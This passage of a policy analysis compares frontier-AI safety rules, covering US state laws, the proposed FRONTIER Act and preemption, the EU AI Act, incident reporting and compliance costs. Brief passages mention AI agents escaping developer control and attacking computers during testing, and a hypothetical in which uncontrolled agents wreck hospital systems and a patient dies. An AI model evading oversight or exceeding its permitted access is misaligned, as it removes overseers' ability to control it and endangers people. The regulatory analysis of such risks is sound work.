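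The precursor list is meant to let the government act on early warning signs, because a test for superintelligence itself might come too late. But the earlier the signs, the more existing systems have them. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* made this objection in the magazine Reason in November. Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

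A mistaken classification also harms a developer much more under a ban, where the developer loses the product, than under a reporting law. A rough capability test is therefore easier to justify in Warner's bill than in a ban, if the bill's duties remain mostly testing and disclosure.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state law

Section 9 of the July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois SB 315 as examples of the laws section 9 targets. The bill doesn't define "new", but the summary makes it hard to argue that the existing laws would survive.

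States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. States could also protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, because protecting employees isn't one of the three areas.

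The incident clause is broader than the rest of the bill. A developer has federal reporting duties only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. But the clause blocks states from requiring reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size. A state might be unable to make a developer report the failures of a small medical model, even though federal law wouldn't require those reports either. Carson has warned that the drafting could affect laws protecting patients and consumers.

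Timing is another problem. The preemption clause has no delay, while most of the federal duties do:

| Subject | When states would lose the power | When the federal duty would start |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to a government agency | On enactment | When the federal reporting system opened, up to 180 days later |
| Safety frameworks and compliance audits | On enactment | One year after enactment, or later for new companies |
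| Assessment by a licensed verifier | On enactment | At least one year after the first suitable verifier got its licence |

The government would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers before it could issue licences under them. If it used all that time, very large developers wouldn't need a verifier for at least a year and a half. By then, the bill would already have preempted Illinois's audit requirement. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but still wanted Congress to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. This gap seems the easiest of the bill's faults to fix, because Congress could make each part of the preemption clause take effect when the matching federal duty did.

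The July bill narrowed the June draft's preemption to three subjects but removed its three-year limit. States would keep authority over more subjects than under the June draft, but Congress would no longer have to revisit the preemption after three years.

### The case for and against preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer releases one model to the whole country and can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with a clear, uniform standard. A federal agency could also examine classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that California's disaster agency may never see.

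According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the chief economist of CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a projection that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, while the FRONTIER Act was aimed mainly at three similar frontier safety laws. Those three share a compute threshold and a revenue test, so replacing them would save large developers much less than the $600 billion estimate suggests.

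Illinois has added mandatory audits to the model that California and New York use, and another state could go further by adding tests or setting a lower threshold. Preemption is valuable to developers partly because it would protect them from future state laws as well as existing ones.

That is also the main objection to it. In a statement quoted by Roll Call (2026), Carson said the June draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states had protected people for two decades while Congress stalled. The Hugging Face attack, for example, exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of an incident, which California can close with a new law. If Congress adopted the July bill and a later incident exposed a gap in the federal definition, states would have to wait for Congress to close it. Lowering the compute threshold would also take an act of Congress,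 because the Under Secretary couldn't do it.

State laws also give Congress evidence about what works. The three states have different reporting deadlines and audit rules, and it is not yet clear whether Illinois's audits are useful. Replacing all three laws now would leave Congress with few results to compare.

Preemption has had little success in Congress so far. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has since tried other approaches, including an executive order in December 2025 and a legislative plan in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules could displace a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group,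 replied that the commission had no authority to displace state law, and made a similar argument about the president (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). If EPIC is right, preemption requires a statute, which gives opponents in Congress considerable power to bargain over the safety duties that come with it.

### The November revisions and the next Congress

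Trahan changed position on November 19, 2026, when she released a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act. In July she had promised developers a single national standard. The updated bill would instead set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. She said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy,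 a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so developers can't yet tell whether the bill would cover them.

A federal floor would let states respond to new dangers, but it needs a way to decide which law is more protective. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report incidents, which is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but its whistleblower protections are stronger than anything in the July bill. If courts compared whole laws, they would have to weigh the slower deadline against the stronger whistleblower protections. If they compared individual provisions, California could keep only its stronger rules, and developers would have to follow a mixture of state and federal duties, which many companies would consider the same patchwork they have now.

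Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, is preparing to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again, as Datoc and Sivak report in *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (2026). These changes should help bills that preserve stronger state laws and make the July version of the FRONTIER Act harder to revive.

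A federal floor, which states could exceed, won't necessarily make any of these bills easier to enact. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will need some Republican support, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. His administration has asked for a single, light national standard, which a floor wouldn't provide. Companies that were willing to accept audits and incident reports in return for relief from state law might also withdraw their support.

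## December 2026: who is covered, and for what, under each set of rules

A developer with customers in the EU and the United States has to check each model against several sets of rules, and the results often differ. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 are law but take effect on January 1, 2027. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme, and the FRONTIER Act is a bill that Congress hasn't passed.

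| Rules | Trigger | Legal effect of crossing it | Who receives reports | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | Who can change the threshold, and in which direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Above 10^25, a rebuttable presumption of systemic risk; extra safety duties either way | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission, up or down, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
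| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Duties apply automatically | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Legislature, up or down |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Duties apply automatically | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Legislature, up or down |
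| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Duties apply automatically | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Legislature, up or down |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified level of hacking ability | Developer may give the government access for up to 30 days | No reports required | None | None | Director of the NSA, up or down |
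| FRONTIER Act (bill, not law) | More than 10^26 operations; revenue and AI spending for heavier duties | Duties would apply automatically | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day for reporting failures | Under Secretary, up only; Congress, up or down |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of RAISE on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois is phasing its law in, giving large frontier developers until January 1, 2028 to publish a safety framework and start yearly audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

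### Five cases

The five cases below assume that each model can do a wide range of tasks. They also assume that its developer sells it in the EU and all three states, except in the last case. All five cases use the New York and Illinois laws as they will apply from January.

| Case | EU AI Act | Three state laws | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 model, very large company | Upper tier, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Covered only if it passes the cyber threshold | Not covered |
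| 5 × 10^24 model, strong at hacking | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Probably covered, if the developer asks | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 model, start-up with $40 million in revenue | Upper tier, unless the start-up rebuts the presumption | Lighter duties | Covered only if it passes the cyber threshold | Lowest tier, or possibly the next |
| Another company's open model, fine-tuned with 10^25 FLOP | Depends on the original's training compute | Unclear if the total passes 10^26; otherwise not covered | Covered only if it passes the cyber threshold | Same as the state laws |
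| 3 × 10^26 model, used only inside its developer | Disputed | Covered, with more duties for large developers | Little practical effect | Covered, with more duties for large developers |

### A 4 × 10^25 model from a very large company

This model took about as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 405B. In the EU, the company has the upper-tier safety duties unless it rebuts the presumption. The state laws don't cover the model, whatever the company's revenue, because their revenue test only adds duties for developers that already have a model above 10^26. Some very capable models, possibly including GPT-5, fall between the EU and state thresholds.

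A company that also has a model above 10^26 is a frontier developer, but its framework and incident reports only have to cover the larger model. California's whistleblower protection is broader in AGORA's copy of SB 53, covering safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of the developer's foundation models, including those below the threshold. The matching protection in Illinois covers only dangers from frontier models.

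When a large training run fails, the developer can also use the model's poor performance to contest the EU's presumption, but not the fixed condition in state law. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that performs worse than models anyone can download. In the EU, the developer can send the Commission benchmark results and ask to leave the upper tier. In California, the model is a frontier model regardless of its scores, so the developer must publish a transparency report if it releases the model.

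Under the fixed condition, a developer knows immediately whether it is covered, and officials don't have to make a judgement. In the EU, a developer has to follow the upper-tier rules until the Commission decides. A developer with a weak model might spend less by complying than by arguing that those rules shouldn't apply.

### A 5 × 10^24 model with strong hacking ability

This model used half the compute of the EU threshold and a twentieth of the state threshold. In the EU, its provider has only the basic duties unless the Commission designates the model.

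To designate it, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider could argue that being very good at one task doesn't make a model equivalent to the most advanced models overall. The Commission could answer that the Act's criteria include autonomy and access to tools, and that a very good hacking model can have an impact across the EU. The Commission probably has the better argument, since the law lets it rely on impact alone. But it would struggle to designate a program that could only hack, because that might not be a general-purpose model at all.

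None of the state laws requires a report about this model, even after it has attacked someone. California and Illinois only encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. A state attorney general could still sue under general laws, as California did after the Hugging Face attack.

Executive Order 14409 is the only American scheme in the table whose trigger fits the danger. But it relies on the developer to come forward, and the unpublished framework reportedly covers only closed models, so a developer can publish a model's weights without any government test. The Commerce Department could still try to use export control law, as it did against Anthropic's Fable 5, if officials knew about the model in time.

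### A 2 × 10^26 model from a start-up with $40 million in revenue

At the chip rental prices used earlier, this training run would cost between $140 million and $250 million, at least three and a half times the start-up's yearly revenue. Investors must be paying for most of it. The EU has no size test, so the start-up has the same safety duties as Google. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, well over a third of its revenue, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

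In the three states, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has only the lighter duties, mainly a basic transparency report and incident reports. But if a company with more than $500 million in revenue controls the start-up, the states add the two companies' revenue together and the heavier duties apply. The states don't add the revenue of a minority investor that lacks control.

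The start-up's duties are also hard to enforce. Under all three laws, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for missing reports. California's Attorney General might try to use the Unfair Competition Law, which carries much smaller penalties. California employees who suffer retaliation can sue the start-up themselves.

The FRONTIER Act would be stricter with this company if Congress passed it. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), would make every frontier developer, whatever its size, liable for up to $1 million per violation per day. It adds up revenue over 36 months, so a start-up that earned $40 million last year and $15 million the year before would pass its $50 million revenue test. The start-up would become a large frontier developer if it had also spent at least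 $1 billion on AI over the same 36 months.

### Fine-tuning another company's open model with 10^25 FLOP

If the original model used more training compute, a fine-tuner is less likely to be responsible in the EU but more likely to be responsible under the US state laws. The European Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original compute, whereas the state laws add the two amounts together.

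| Original model's training compute | EU | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Fine-tuner becomes the provider; the total of 1.5 × 10^25 probably puts the model in the upper tier | Total below 10^26: no duties |
| 2 × 10^25 | Fine-tuner becomes the provider of an upper-tier model | Total below 10^26: no duties |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | Modification is only 26 percent: no provider duties | Total below 10^26: no duties |
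| 9.5 × 10^25 | Modification is only 11 percent: no provider duties | Total is 1.05 × 10^26: unclear |
| Unknown and impossible to estimate, but above 10^25 | Fine-tuner becomes the provider, because the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24 | Nobody outside the original developer can work out the total |

For this company, the EU duties stop once the original model has used 3 × 10^25 operations or more, and possible state duties begin just above 9 × 10^25. Between those amounts, neither system requires a safety report on the changes unless the Commission makes an exception for a significant modification. Yet $7 million or more of further training could change a model a great deal.

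The 9.5 × 10^25 case is unclear because New York copied California's ambiguous definition of a frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead defines one as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with enough computing power. A court could read either definition to require that one company use the whole amount itself, or to count the computing power used in the original training as well. The second reading fits the purpose of the laws better, because otherwise two companies could share a project and both avoid the threshold.

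The federal scheme reportedly excludes open models, but the exclusion might not apply to a version that a company fine-tunes and keeps private. In that case, the company could ask the government to test its version, even though the original open model would be exempt.

### A 3 × 10^26 model used only inside its developer

A developer may keep its most capable model for its own staff, perhaps to write code or help design the next model. Such a model can still escape its developer's control or attack other computers, as OpenAI's agents did during testing in July 2026.

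Under SB 53, a developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, even if it never releases the model. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. But a large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively internally, and how it deals with a model that gets around oversight.

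The large developer must also send the state regular summaries of its internal-use risk assessments. It can choose any reasonable schedule in California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the supervising office to agree to the schedule, and Illinois has a similar rule, so regulators in New York and Illinois could object if a company proposed to report once every two years.

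A smaller frontier developer has none of these internal-use duties. If the start-up in the earlier case kept its model inside the company, California officials would normally learn of the model only after a critical safety incident, and most categories of incident require that harm has already occurred.

New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A Californian company would have no duties under the law for a model it trained and used entirely outside New York. The law would almost certainly cover a model released nationally, because people in New York would use it.

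In the EU, the duties fall on a "provider", which normally means a company that has placed a model on the market. The Act defines placing on the market as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. On a narrow reading, a company that never lets anyone else use its model hasn't supplied it and so isn't a provider. The Act also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

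The Commission reads the law more broadly. It treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market, at least when the use is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A model that handles customer complaints would meet the first condition, and one that screens job applicants in Paris would meet the second. A model that writes most of the code for a product sold in the EU is harder to classify, because the company might have been able to write the code without it.

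*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. *Beyond Training* cites research by Matteo Pistillo that finds only narrow exceptions for AI systems used internally. The Act's recital on internal use supports this view, because it exempts some purely internal uses but not models with systemic risk. Supporters of the narrow reading of the Act's scope can answer that a recital helps courts interpret the duties in the articles but can't add new ones.

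The broad reading seems stronger for a model that supports the company's products, and the narrow one for a model used only for research on American servers. The Commission wrote "at least", which leaves it room to cover more uses later, but no court has decided the question.

Many internal models may be covered because the Commission treats every version that a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If a company sells a version with strong safeguards and keeps one without them for its staff, both belong to a model that is already on the market, so the company has to manage the risks of the internal version too.

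A company could use distillation to get around this rule. It could keep its 3 × 10^26 model internal, train a smaller model from scratch on the larger one's outputs, and sell only the smaller one. The two come from different pre-training runs, so they wouldn't count as one model. The Commission could argue that the larger model was essential for providing the smaller one, but its guidance doesn't settle whether a model used only to create a product is essential for providing it.

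Developers that intend to release the model in the EU have less room to argue, because the Commission expects them to notify it of the model during development. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

Executive Order 14409 has little practical effect on internal models. In the text published by the White House, the access period comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so a company with no such plan has no obvious reason to start the period. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use through regular summaries from large developers, and licensed verifiers would also examine it at very large ones.

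### Published documents and confidential reports

The Commission gets more information about a covered model than any state does, but the states require developers to publish more. A company that signs the EU Code sends its test results to the AI Office in confidence, and the AI Act requires developers to publish only a summary of the training content. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, though they can make justified redactions.

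Publication lets outsiders check a company's promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework because the framework was public. But a company can leave out trade secrets or security details, so outsiders often can't see the test results they would need to judge a promise. Under California's law, a developer must explain any redactions and keep the original for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to send the government the unredacted copy.

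New York's office can add reporting or publication duties by regulation, such as a duty to provide more information after an incident. It can't require reports on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, because the law's definition of a frontier model excludes such a model. Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Incident reports are confidential in all three states and generally in the EU. The public can also send reports to California, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials may share the reports with the governor and legislature, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may be redacted. The first yearly summaries of incidents are due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Until then,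 Congress will have little evidence for comparing the states' reporting rules.

### One incident and several supervisors

A serious incident in 2027 could require reports to six authorities. Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code loses control of a group of AI agents built on a frontier model. The agents damage a hospital's computers in the EU so badly that they can't be restored, and a patient dies. If other patients are still in danger, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. It has two days to report the damage to the EU's AI Office, because hospitals are critical infrastructure. It has until the end of the third day to report to New York's office and to both the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General in Illinois, and until day 15 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

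All of these authorities need much the same facts, so the company could write one report and adapt it. Deciding whether each law applies is harder. If the agents had damaged the computers without hurting anyone, the company would still have to report to the AI Office but probably not to the states. The same would be true if someone stole the model's weights.

Dividing the work among states also makes it harder for any one authority to see patterns in incidents. New York's office, California and Illinois can share reports with other government bodies, but these laws don't require them to pool the reports. The AI Office supervises all providers of general-purpose models in the EU, so it can compare incidents across companies more easily.

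The EU's maximum penalties are also much larger than the states'. A large developer that hid one incident from all three states would face at most $3 million in total if it was a first violation in each. The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Developers therefore have much more reason to worry about the EU's vague deadline than about the states' precise ones.

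### Whether one safety framework is enough

The four main duties look similar in the United States and the European Union. CSIS compared state bills and laws with the EU Code, a proposal from Anthropic, and a set of pledges companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In all of them, developers are expected to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, at least in redacted or summarised form.

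The state and EU rules differ on which models and risks a framework must cover. All the state proposals include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human oversight. The EU also includes harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law it examined. A company could therefore start with a framework that meets the EU Code and add what the states require, while a framework written only for California would not cover everything the EU requires.

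Using one document for both jurisdictions has a legal disadvantage. SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. If the developer published its EU framework unchanged in California, a promise it made only to satisfy the Commission could become enforceable there too, at least if it concerned catastrophic risk. A developer might prefer to publish a narrower framework in California and keep its other commitments separate.

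Anthropic published a separate compliance framework before SB 53 took effect, while OpenAI continued to use its Preparedness Framework. Outsiders can't compare these documents with everything the companies gave the AI Office, because much of that material is confidential. The public record therefore supports the claim that companies could reuse much of the work, but it isn't enough to measure how much they do.

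Lawyers describe the three American laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, because leading developers offer their models in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The laws share the same compute and revenue thresholds, so "national standard" is more accurate about who must report, but "patchwork" better describes the rules on audits, deadlines and filings.

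### Recognising another government's rules

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's rules and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard instead must tell the office. A developer that does so violates SB 53 if it breaks the federal standard.

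California can recognise a federal guidance document as well as a law or regulation, so in principle it could accept a voluntary federal standard. The framework under Executive Order 14409 doesn't seem suitable, because companies said it contained no process for public incident reports and nobody has published its text. The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would probably qualify if they became law, since they cover more events than SB 53 and have a shorter deadline. Congress could then reduce duplicate reporting without displacing the state law.

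New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it. Developers then follow only one set of reporting rules, and the state still gets the information. Illinois sets more conditions for recognising a federal standard, including independent audits substantially equivalent to its own, but recognition there could cover other parts of the state law as well as incident reporting.

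SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government. A confidentiality agreement for early testing could therefore limit what the developer tells California, but only if the agreement is a contract and the developer can't comply with both it and SB 53. RAISE has no matching clause, so the same agreement might leave the developer with conflicting duties in New York.

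None of the three state laws recognises compliance with EU rules. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have done so for a different purpose. According to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the bill would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to do one of three things: publish both a safety protocol and a transparency report, agree to be bound by EU safety requirements, or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill text refers to requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, which deals with codes of practice.

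That arrangement would reward companies for joining the EU Code, but it also shows a risk of recognition. The bill would protect them from lawsuits in Illinois in return for a promise made to another regulator, even if Illinois had no power to check whether they kept it. That protection would be worth far more to a company than a saving on paperwork.

The EU doesn't automatically recognise American compliance either. A company that hasn't signed the Code can show the Commission its Californian framework, but it has to explain why its measures are adequate. That explanation would have to cover the risks and incidents that California's rules leave out.

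### What compliance costs

The available estimates cover different laws and different costs. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal might have taken each company 333 hours a year. At an assumed $300 an hour, that is about $100,000, or less than 0.1 percent of the $125 million in chip rental for a training run of 10^26 operations. But the proposal would mainly have required companies to answer questions, and it didn't include a requirement for a safety framework, new tests or an audit.

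The Future Society's estimate for the EU was higher, at about 1 percent of development costs for models trained with around 10^24 operations. It was made before the Act became law, and companies can't safely apply the same percentage to a much larger model. Writing a framework costs about the same whether training costs $10 million or $1 billion, while testing may become more expensive as models become more capable.

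CCIA's $600 billion estimate of the savings from preemption doesn't help here, because it consists mostly of projected tax revenue.

New York and Illinois also divide the cost of administering their laws among large frontier developers. If New York's office cost $5 million a year and ten companies shared it equally, each would pay $500,000. Companies must also keep their ownership filings up to date. A late filing can cost $1,000 a day in either state, or $365,000 for a full year. These amounts are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and smaller frontier developers don't have to pay the fees.

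Audits and outside testing will probably cost more than filing the reports, but Illinois's first compulsory audits won't begin until 2028. Companies that already test their models will pay mainly for the outside auditor and the extra documents. A company that has never done such tests will have to pay for them too, so an average across all developers would be a poor estimate of what the law costs a new developer.
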